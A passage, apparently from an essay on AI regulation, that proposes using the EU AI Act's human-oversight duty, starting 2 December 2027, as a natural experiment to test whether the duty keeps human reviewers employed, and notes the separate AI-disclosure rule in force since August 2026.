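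European law will provide a test when the oversight duty for the AI Act's listed uses starts on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's research service notes that the bodies writing the technical standards had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If the date holds, researchers could compare firms whose AI falls under the duty with similar firms whose AI doesn't, before and after it starts. A fall in μ only among the first group would show that the duty works, at least in keeping reviewers employed. Someone would have to start counting reviewers in 2027 to have figures from before the duty. A related rule, in force since 2 August 2026, requires firms to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, as Mills reports, but a customer who learns this still doesn't know whether a person has checked the result.
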